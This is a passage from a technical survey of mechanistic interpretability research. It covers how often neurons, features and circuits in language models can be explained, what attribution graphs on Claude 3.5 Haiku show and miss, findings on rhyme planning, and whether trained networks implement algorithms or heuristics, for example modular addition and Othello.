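| 300 neurons in ordinary language models | One rule explained 80 percent of the strongest activations | About 35% |
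| 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL | GPT-4's explanation scored at least 0.8 | About 0.3% |
| 144 heads in GPT-2 small | The ten leading features were all closely related | About 10% |
| 360 attention features in GPT-2 small | A researcher judged the feature interpretable from a page of examples | About 80% |

The third column can't be used to rank neurons, heads and features by how understandable they are, because each row uses a different standard, shown in the second column. Isolating the effect of the standard requires keeping the same parts and scores and changing only the cut-off.

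Results from CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, cover the 96 units in the first layer of an image network. For each unit, a program compared the image regions where the unit was strongly active with regions that people had labelled "sky", "red", "veined" and so on. The score is the area the two sets of regions share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

At the laboratory's cut-off of 0.04, 13 of the 96 units pass, or 14 percent. At 0.10, only three do, or 3 percent. Both cut-offs are lenient, since even a score of 0.10 means that the two sets share only 10 percent of their combined area. Two more units have scores that round to 0.04 but fall just short, and counting them would raise the rate at that cut-off to 16 percent.

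The list of permitted labels matters as much as the cut-off. Only 14 percent of these first-layer units pass, yet Olah's team could place about 85 percent of InceptionV1's first layer in two families. The networks differ, but a more likely reason is that the program had to choose from a fixed list of colours, textures and objects, none of which fits "edge tilted to the left" well. Olah's team noticed the same problem in InceptionV1, where one neuron's best-matching label was "cat", although it seemed to detect whiskers pointing left.

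Human raters also apply different cut-offs, even when they follow the same instructions. In the study by Elhage and colleagues, one rater passed about 20 percent of the ordinary neurons and the other two passed about 40 percent. The stricter rater was less willing to ignore small activations. All three passed about 60 percent of the modified neurons, so the measured improvement depended on the rater's strictness. The new design tripled the pass rate for the strictest rater and raised it by half for the other two.

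The same is true of the heads. In an earlier write-up of their survey, the researchers counted another eight heads whose ten leading features were all related except for one or two. Including them raises the number of heads with one main job from 14 to 22, or from 10 to 15 percent. Another four heads clearly had two jobs.

It can also be hard to tell whether a head has one job or several. The top ten features of head 5.10 all respond to the topic of a passage and favour words that suit it. Krzyzanowski counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but the researchers say it could equally be a general "context" head.

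### What the strongest examples leave out

A label based on a neuron's strongest activations may describe only a small part of what it does. Suppose a neuron activates strongly on 200 tokens, all in web addresses, and weakly on 20,000 tokens of many other kinds. A rater who sees the top 20 passages will confidently label it "web addresses", but that label covers only 1 percent of the tokens on which the neuron is active. Even if each strong activation is ten times the size of a weak one, the label covers only 9 percent of the neuron's total activation.

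This seems to happen in practice. One neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model responds to base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits, but also to program code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. The stronger activations of the sparse autoencoder's features also fitted the researchers' interpretations better than the weaker ones.

Elhage and colleagues had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning in general. In a note added to their paper, they said later experiments had made them more pessimistic about judging neurons by the examples that activate them most, especially in models designed to make strong activations clean. Their figure of about 35 percent is therefore best read as the share of ordinary neurons that look clear when strongly active.

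Top examples also can't show where a part fails to activate. If a neuron responds to some mentions of music but not others, every passage a rater sees will mention music, and the label "music" will look right. To test for this, researchers need another way to find cases where the part should activate.

For one feature of the one-layer model, the Anthropic researchers wrote a formula that scored text for how much it looked like base64. The feature's activations correlated with this score at only 0.38. The researchers think this is mainly because the formula was too broad and also picked up hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. But the label "base64" was too broad as well, because the dictionary contained three features that would all look like base64 to a hurried rater. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text.

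Kissane and colleagues tested a feature that predicts "board" when the current word was followed by "board" earlier in the text, as when "black" appears again after "black" and "board" have appeared together. They wrote a program to detect this pattern. When the feature was strongly active, the pattern was nearly always present, but weaker activations included some false positives. In a million tokens, they found 68 cases where the pattern was present but the feature was inactive. They read all 68 and concluded that "board" was not the right prediction in any of them, often because another word was a better prediction.

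That is good support for a label, but it took far more work than any survey could do for each part. The researchers also chose this one feature as an illustration. When they tried similar checks on some heads, the results were messier because their first descriptions were often too broad. For instance, a head described as continuing sequences might continue only whole numbers. Nobody has tested a random sample of labels this strictly, so it is unclear how far the 80 percent figure for attention features would fall.

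### From a label to a mechanism

Even a label that predicts every activation describes only when a part is active. An account of the mechanism also has to explain what causes the activation and how it affects the rest of the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could make the model begin the next word with a capital letter, or it could add one to a count of sentences. The automatic explanation would be the same in both cases.

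Two heads with the same label can work differently. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues asked why the model would have both. The leading features suggested that head 5.1 continues a sequence only after a match of two or more tokens, whereas 5.5 requires only one. The researchers tested this by changing a token in passages with a longer match so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token it would have copied fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43.

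Wang and colleagues had shown that some heads in the indirect object circuit pass on where the repeated name first occurs, but not how the model represents that position. Kissane and colleagues also studied this circuit, removing features from layer 5 one at a time, and found three that mattered. Examples of these features suggested that the model records whether the repeated name came before or after the "and" in "Mary and John".

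They tested this idea, which the labels had suggested, without using the autoencoder. They patched in activations from sentences with different names and extra text, but with the repeated name still on the same side of "and". This preserved 93 percent of the logit difference, measured against removing the activations altogether. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43 percent.

Labelled features may also leave out part of the computation. The 4,096 features in Anthropic's one-layer model recovered 79 percent of what the MLP contributed to prediction, so a perfect label for each would still leave about a fifth unexplained. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5 percent, but that is 32 times as many features to understand. Tracing how features affect each other is a separate difficulty, which is why Dunefsky uses transcoders.

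The strongest evidence on this point from InceptionV1 comes from the work on curve detectors, not from the sorting into families. Olah's team wrote a short program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers by hand to produce working curve detectors, which required knowing how each layer uses the one before it. The team also wrote two articles and presented seven lines of evidence on a handful of curve detectors, whereas raters in the study by Elhage and colleagues had one or two minutes per neuron. Even so, *Curve Detectors*, the first of the two articles, does not claim that every neuron is meaningful.

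Even the most thorough account of a single attention head leaves part of its effect unexplained. *Copy Suppression* studies head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had classed as a negative name mover, and finds that it has a more general role. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score, which keeps the model from copying too readily. This account explains 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model. The head was also a favourable case, because it has one main role across all kinds of text. The survey found that this looked plausible for at most 14 of the 144 heads.

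## How often can researchers explain what a language model does on a given prompt or task?

Researchers can know what many parts of a model respond to and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. The clearest published success rate for explaining answers comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. The researchers report that their method gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

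### Building an attribution graph

The method produces an attribution graph, which shows the features that led to one output on one prompt and how strongly they influenced each other. One of the team's prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised the whole association.

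Before looking at any prompt, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder. It works like the transcoders described earlier, except that each feature can also write to all later layers, so one feature can replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

To explain what Haiku does on a prompt, the researchers run the prompt through it and replace its MLPs with the features. The features never match the MLPs exactly, so the researchers add a correction, called an error node, at every layer and position to make up the difference. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The altered network gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the features are good, because the error nodes supply whatever the features lack.

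Fixing the attention patterns makes the rest of the calculation simple. The input to each feature is a sum of contributions from words, error nodes and earlier features, and a contribution from a feature is a product:

contribution of A to B = activation of A × weight from A to B

The researchers can therefore work backwards from "Austin" and calculate how much each earlier part of the computation contributed to it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes those with little influence on the output. People then label each remaining feature by looking at passages that activate it, and group similar features. In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to use both routes.

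This is still a hypothesis, because the graph describes the altered network. The researchers tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand, so they could not adjust them to fit the result, but they had some freedom in how they intervened. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, says that they typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

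### What the graphs miss

An error node has no inputs, so tracing stops there. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph is affected in two ways. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or the prompt's words rather than from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score counts only the influence that researchers can trace from the prompt's words to the output without meeting an error node. In an example graph for an 18-layer research model, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so 39 percent of the influence on the output began at error nodes.

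Pruning also makes the graphs less complete. One graph for an acronym had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55, and 0.58 with 27. Haiku's graphs probably miss more than the research model's, because the features approximated Haiku's MLPs less well, with a normalised error of 21.7 percent compared with 11.5 percent for the research model.

On some prompts, so many nodes are error nodes that researchers can interpret almost nothing. For example, Haiku refused a malware request written in jumbled letters and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

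Fixing the attention patterns causes a different failure. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended there because the earlier "Sally" followed "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this kind of prediction with induction heads in much smaller models, so the graph is less informative than older methods in this case. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this problem made their graphs "essentially useless".

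The graphs also omit inactive features, although their inactivity can matter. Haiku has features that make it decline to answer. These are active by default, but features for a familiar name suppress them. The researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, to find the features that had been suppressed.

The labels on a graph can also make features seem more general than they are. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A label such as "say during" refers to a group of narrower features that the researchers put together, and the features in the group change from prompt to prompt.

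### What the quarter measures

Lindsey and colleagues say that their success rate is difficult to quantify precisely. They don't report how many prompts it is based on, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. They used their own judgement to decide what counted as "satisfying" and set no score that a graph had to reach. They also chose the prompts, presumably ones on which they hoped to find something.

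Randomly drawn text could give a higher rate, because many words are easy to predict and a short graph might explain them well enough. But it could also give a lower rate, because few passages contain a single neat intermediate step like the one in the Dallas prompt. The rate also depends on what counts as insight. A prompt could count towards the quarter if the researchers learned something interesting about it without understanding most of its graph.

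The one-quarter success rate also depends on how much effort the researchers put into each graph. When a graph works, according to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, though validation can take longer. They do not say how long they spent on the graphs that did not work. The method also has known blind spots, especially attention, so its failures on three-quarters of the prompts are weak evidence that those prompts lack a mechanism people could follow.

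Some of the successful explanations may be wrong in their details. Arithmetic is one of the few subjects that allow a systematic check. The team checked each label against every pair of numbers up to 99 and found numerous mistakes in labels based on ordinary text.

If researchers inspected a model this way and found no dangerous mechanism, Lindsey and colleagues would treat that as only modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed one.

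### Replications, and the case of rhyme

No later paper seems to give a comparable rate, though several groups have rebuilt the method. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (August 2025), by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, reports that these replications reproduced many of the original findings. For example, Gemma 2 2B also seems to reach Austin both through Texas and by a shortcut. The graphs for small open models were generally sensible, though they had some parts that nobody could interpret. In many cases, the graphs had too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits.

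By then, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the public website Neuronpedia. Someone could sample a few hundred at random and record how many made sense. This would give a better-founded rate than the one-quarter figure, though only for prompts that people had found interesting enough to try.

Researchers have retested one Haiku result, on rhyming, in enough models to give some idea of how far it extends. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, though the researchers had expected the model to choose its rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

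They found planned words of this kind in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or it may have planned words for which the dictionary lacked features. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) recounts a separate test on a random sample of 25 poems, in which injecting a feature for another word made the line end in that word 70 percent of the time. This doesn't show how often Haiku plans on its own, since the model might follow an injected plan in a poem where it would not have formed one.

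Whether other models plan their rhymes seems to depend on size. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, strengthened features for a new rhyme in models from the Qwen 3 family. In those with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets and found that information about the rhyme also becomes available at the line break as models get larger. But the models may not use that information.

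Results for small models are mostly negative. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B the carrot line and found no evidence of planning. Jacopin tested open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, Jacopin injected a feature for a chosen word at the line break and let the model write the next line. The chosen word was the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change.

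That experiment could have failed because Jacopin picked the wrong features. A second experiment avoided having to choose features by replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin calculates that the design could detect an effect of 1.4 percent, so this failure is more informative than most. If these models form a plan at the line break, it controls very few of their rhymes.

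*What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports evidence of planning in 23 open models, some with only 1 billion parameters. It used different material and measures, so it is unclear whether the two papers conflict.

It is also unclear how much language models plan outside poetry. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes a search for other subjects suited to the line-break test. Code and cooking were unsuitable because the dictionaries had distinct groups of features for rhymes but not for those subjects. Models may plan in those areas too, but this test could not detect it. Rhyme may be the best-known case of planning partly because it is the easiest to detect.

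### From prompts to whole tasks

An attribution graph shows what a model did on one prompt. To explain a task, researchers need an account that holds for all of its prompts, and two studies from 2023 show that this can be hard.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. They wanted to know how the model gets from the right answer to the letter that labels it. The usual methods still worked at this size, and identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs that produce the letter. The researchers had more trouble explaining what the heads do. With ordinary answer labels, some heads seemed to partly represent an answer's place in the list. When the researchers randomised the labels, this account explained only part of the heads' behaviour.

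Two years later, Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. In the graph, the model's answer traced back to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", but this doesn't explain how the model knew that 1945 was right. They then found three features that are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. They still describe their account of how attention uses these features as "significant conjecture". By August 2025 researchers had proposed a version of the method that covers attention, but Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues noted that nobody had reproduced it on open models.

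The other 2023 study, *Fact Finding*, reported a failure. Neel Nanda and three colleagues tried to work out how a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters recalls which sport an athlete plays. They could say roughly where this happens. Early MLPs combine the parts of the athlete's name and look up the sport, and later attention heads carry the result to the end of the prompt. But the researchers could not explain how the neurons in those MLPs perform the lookup.

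Attribution graphs have not filled this gap. The 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65 percent confidence. In its graph, one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another runs from "Michael Jordan" to features for basketball. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either starting point, the score for "basketball" fell a lot and the other path changed less, which supports this outline. But the graph does not explain how the model looks up Jordan's sport. They grouped together the features that respond to his name, although some also respond to unrelated things, and one is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

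Published circuits have also held up unevenly. Shi and colleagues tested four circuits from trained models, and none matched the full model by their strict standard. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso tested the circuits for indirect objects, later years and Python documentation by searching for the inputs on which each circuit departs furthest from the full model. On the worst inputs, the circuits for indirect objects and documentation behaved very differently from the model, although these inputs were ordinary examples of the task. Average scores hide such cases, as Miller and colleagues had also found for indirect objects.

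The later experiments on networks with a built-in circuit suggest that the tests are partly to blame, because ablation can give a circuit inputs it would never get inside the whole model.

A second method can also give a different account of a task that researchers had already explained. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used a cross-layer transcoder to study how GPT-2 completes a year. Some of the features apply only to a narrow range of years. For instance, one is active when the starting year ends in a number close to 11, and promotes larger numbers. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The earlier circuit had not suggested these special cases. The transcoder may have produced some of them, because its training rewards sparse features and may split one general rule into many narrow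 ones.

### How much performance survives

Researchers can also test an explanation by putting the explained parts in place of the originals and measuring how well the model still works. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with features from their largest dictionary for it, which had 10 million features. They added no error nodes and let attention run as usual. The most probable next token stayed the same on 50 percent of prompts.

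They drew these prompts at random but kept only those where the original model was right with less than 80 percent confidence. This removed the easiest tokens, so the match on ordinary text would probably be higher. The test is also demanding because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, so errors can build up through the network.

In other ways the test is lenient, because it doesn't require an explanation of attention and it counts a feature whether or not anyone can say what it means. As a hypothetical example, suppose that people label 80 percent of features correctly and that every path from the prompt to the answer passes through two features. If the mistakes are independent, both labels are correct on 64 percent of the paths. With the example graph's replacement score of 0.61, correctly labeled paths would account for about 39 percent of the influence on the answer.

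A network with the same outputs may also use different mechanisms. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the original model and in the altered network behind the graph, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs did fairly well at ranking how strongly features affect each other, with a correlation of 0.72 between the predicted influence and the measured effect of ablation.

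There is no such figure for the simplified diagrams that most readers of the Haiku paper will remember. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour such diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about mathematics. This is a fair reason not to expect a high score, but the part of the graph that people understand still has no score.

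A subgraph can also reproduce a model's output without explaining it. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, can reconstruct the most probable part of the output in a variety of models. Matching a model's top token may therefore require much less of the network than matching all its probabilities.

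A stricter test replaces the features' real activations with ones predicted from descriptions that people or language models have written. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tried this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025). They approximated one MLP with a transcoder and had a language model describe the transcoder's features. A language model then predicted from these descriptions how active each feature would be. When Paulo and Belrose ran the original model with the predicted activations, its loss rose about as much as when they set the transcoder's output to zero.

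They conclude that explanations need more detail. A large dictionary makes the task harder because nearly all of its features should be inactive at any moment. If 50 of 30,000 features are active and the predictions wrongly activate 1 percent of the rest, about 300 false features will outnumber the 50 real ones. A description can therefore be right 99 percent of the time and still be far too imprecise to replace the feature.

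## When researchers do find a mechanism, is it an algorithm?

A network can have a mechanism without having an algorithm in the programmer's sense. It might add two numbers by one procedure that works for every pair, or by combining thousands of rules such as "if the first number is even, favour these answers". Researchers could explain either one part by part and count that as a success, but only the first would support the claim that training produces algorithms.

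### One procedure or many rules

An algorithm here means a compact procedure that treats all the inputs of a task in the same way. A heuristic covers only some inputs and may be wrong about a few of those. A network built from heuristics adds up many small contributions, and it gets the right answer if enough of them favor it. A lookup table, at the opposite extreme from an algorithm, has a separate entry for every input.

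Two kinds of evidence help to distinguish an algorithm from a collection of heuristics. The first is the length of the description, which stays short for an algorithm however many inputs there are but grows for a list of heuristics. The second is performance outside the training range, because a general procedure should keep working on longer or larger inputs, while a rule tied to particular inputs doesn't apply to new ones. Neither is decisive, since a long list may have a short description that nobody has noticed, and a network may extrapolate in one direction and fail in another.

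### Adding on a circle

The clearest algorithm anyone has found in a trained network is in the small transformer mentioned earlier, which adds numbers as on a clock face. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) described it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network has one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. (A 12-hour clock adds modulo 12, so five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock.) There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The network trained on 30 percent of them and eventually got almost all of the others right, which it could not have done by just memorizing the training answers.

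The network turns each number into an angle:

angle of a = w × a, where w = 2πk / 113

Here *k* is a whole number, the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It then combines the two points using the standard identities for adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

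sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The circle takes care of the remainder, because moving 113 steps makes a whole number of turns and ends where it started. Finally, the network scores every candidate answer *c*:

score of c = cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, and here that happens only when *c* is the right remainder. The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate *c*, so the output weights can store them.

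For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With *k* = 1, each step is 360/7 = 51.4 degrees, so 5 sits at 257.1 degrees (cosine −0.22, sine −0.97) and 4 at 205.7 degrees (cosine −0.90, sine −0.43). The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum, which is the point at 102.9 degrees, two steps round the circle. The table gives the scores with this frequency alone and with the scores for *k* = 2 added.

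| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 1 and k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 |

The second frequency raises the winning margin from 0.38 to 1.60, because both waves peak at the right answer but give their next-highest scores to different wrong answers. The extra frequencies matter more with 113 numbers, because any single frequency would give two wrong answers a score of 0.998. The trained network adds the scores of five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

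Nanda and colleagues checked this account against both the weights and the behaviour. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95 percent of the variance in the network's logits across all questions and candidate answers. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85 percent of the variance in activation. When they replaced those 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by 3 percent and the accuracy stayed the same. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits badly hurt performance. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70 percent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. This is very unusual in this literature.

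The network learns a separate set of numbers for each of its 113 inputs and has none for a 114th. Its algorithm therefore cannot extend to larger inputs, and none of this evidence comes from extrapolation.

The conditions were also about as favourable as they could be, with a single task, a complete list of inputs and strong weight decay. Even so, the network needed about 14,000 passes through the data to replace most of what it had memorised with the circular method. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the researchers' networks never reached the general solution. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that only two families of circuits, memorising and generalising, matter for the loss on this task. The generalising circuits vary, however. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that some retrained networks use a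 variant nicknamed "pizza" or run several methods in parallel.

### Heuristics for arithmetic in language models

Language models also learn to add, but from ordinary text, alongside everything else they learn. Two careful studies of how they add reached opposite conclusions.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The numbers ran from 0 to 300, so each was a single token. Patching in Llama 3 8B identified a circuit with 96 percent faithfulness, in which a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer there. About 200 neurons in each of those MLP layers, or 1.5 percent of the layer, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

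The researchers then plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range, including 158, the right answer to 226 − 68. Others are active when a number is even, when it has a certain last digit, or when the two numbers are equal. A program compared each neuron's pattern with a list of such rules and found a match for 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator.

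To test the labels, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy on prompts covered by the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and it generally fell less on other prompts. They also removed neurons belonging to the rules that applied to a particular prompt, which did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. The labels therefore give some accurate information about where each neuron matters.

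The 91 percent figure is less secure. A neuron counted as matching a rule if the rule covered at least 60 percent of the prompts that most activated the neuron. The rule "the first number is even" covers half of all prompts, so a neuron that ignored evenness would score about 50 percent, and a weak preference for even numbers would be enough to pass. The list of rules was also long, with 249 combinations of divisor, remainder and the number they applied to for rules about remainders alone. The researchers had no known answers to check against, so they chose the threshold after estimating the false matches by hand.

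In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the prompts the model got wrong had more relevant neurons than those it got right, but their neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. This doesn't fit well with a simple picture of heuristics, in which the model fails when it lacks a rule for a prompt. In that case, wrong answers should come from prompts with few relevant neurons.

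### A helix for addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J and Pythia again, along with Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of the other models. They began with how a model represents a single number. When they ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360, many of its activations repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, one direction among the activations also rose roughly in a straight line. A point that moves steadily along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, and here the line goes with four circles:

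helix(a) = fixed weights × [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

These nine terms replace 4,096 activations. To test whether the model uses them, the researchers ran it on an addition problem with the wrong first number and patched in the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for an ordinary polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula can't fit just anything.

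Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J adds by a version of the circular method. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn the sum's helix into an answer. For 37 + 48, the circle with period 10 would give the last digit, 5, and the circle with period 100 would favour 85 over 75. All four circles give 85 and 185 the same position, so the model would need the helix's straight line to distinguish them.

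The account lacks its central step. The researchers suspect that GPT-J's MLPs use the same identities as the small transformer, but they could not isolate that calculation, and they say Nanda and colleagues could not either. The gap is minor in the small network, because the formulas reproduce nearly everything on either side of it. It matters more in GPT-J. When the researchers replaced the inputs of its most important neurons with periodic formulas and ablated all the other neurons, the model kept only about 75 percent of the performance that the real inputs gave.

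### Can both accounts be right?

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave that peaks at 2, 7, 12, 17 and so on. A researcher could describe the neuron by its input, as reading the circle with period 5, or by when it activates, as following the rule "the remainder after division by 5 is 2". Nikankin and colleagues list a neuron with this rule for both numbers. They accept that such repeating features take part in addition, but call them a partial view of a larger collection of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the circular method may be one of several that a model uses at once.

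The small transformer's mechanism counts as an algorithm because one formula with a few settings describes most of the neurons, and because the network works better without the remainder. Neither language-model study has a result like that. Neuron counts don't distinguish an algorithm from a collection of heuristics, since the ratios are similar in both kinds of model. The small transformer has one MLP neuron for every 25 questions, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3,200 important neurons for 90,601 addition questions, or one for every 28. Someone who inspected the small network neuron by neuron could easily have classified its stripes and waves as several hundred heuristics.

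The accounts do differ on whether the model works out the sum once and then reads it off, or whether many neurons push separately towards the answer. The evidence for a single sum is that a nine-term helix for a + b fits the activations at the end of the prompt very well, at some layers better than the 27 directions in which those activations vary most. But this shows that the model represents the sum as a helix, not how it computes the sum, which is what would distinguish the two accounts. If models represent 85 as a point on a helix wherever it occurs, many heuristics that all favour 85 might produce the same pattern.

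The studies also used different problems. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of additions right in the 2025 study, which used numbers up to 99 and included instructions in the prompt, but 23 percent in the 2024 study, which used numbers up to 300 and no instructions. GPT-J also represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. It could have a fairly regular method for small sums and patchy rules for larger ones, and then each team's description would be correct for the range it studied. The helix also had 86 percent of the effect of the real activations when patched in for addition, but only about two-thirds for multiplication by 1.5.

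The evidence that models represent numbers in an orderly way is stronger than the evidence that they follow an orderly procedure. The evidence from the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku is also mixed. One path estimates the rough size of a sum, and another determines its last digit.

### Othello

Nikankin and colleagues compare their finding with work from the same year on a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The network is an eight-layer transformer trained only on lists of moves from random games. Probes can read the board state from its activations, and editing those activations changes which moves it predicts as legal. Many people took this as a sign that the network had learned the rules of the game.

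Researchers found that a neural network playing Othello keeps track of the board using local rules. In Othello, a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by having a disc at each end of it. One neuron in the network is active when a player has just played on square A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It also misfires if the discs on B4 or C4 belong to the other player, and later layers correct the mistake. For choosing moves, single neurons detected almost perfectly about three-quarters of the 1,036 arrangements that can make a move legal. The researchers' best guess was that the network is a collection of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out a compact algorithm running alongside them.

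A programmer would write one loop that applies the same capture rule to every square. A transformer of this kind has no loop, so it has to check every square at once with different neurons. The programmer's loop would also look like a long list of local checks if it were compiled into an eight-layer network. The network also can't take the finished board from the last move and update it, as a person would, because each layer can only use what earlier layers computed about previous moves.

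A short rule that generates the whole list, such as one capture rule shifted to every square and direction, would therefore be evidence of an algorithm. The A4 neuron is evidence against such a rule, since its own rule does not seem to shift. But it is only one neuron, and a systematic test would have to compare the rules for many squares.

### Networks that run for longer than in training

Recurrent networks do have a loop. They apply the same weights repeatedly, so researchers can test whether they extrapolate by giving them longer inputs or more steps than they had in training. This test is not practical for the models above.

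van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a network with 100 units to read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far is odd. Training used every string of up to 10 digits. The network then gave correct answers on strings of up to 10,000 digits.

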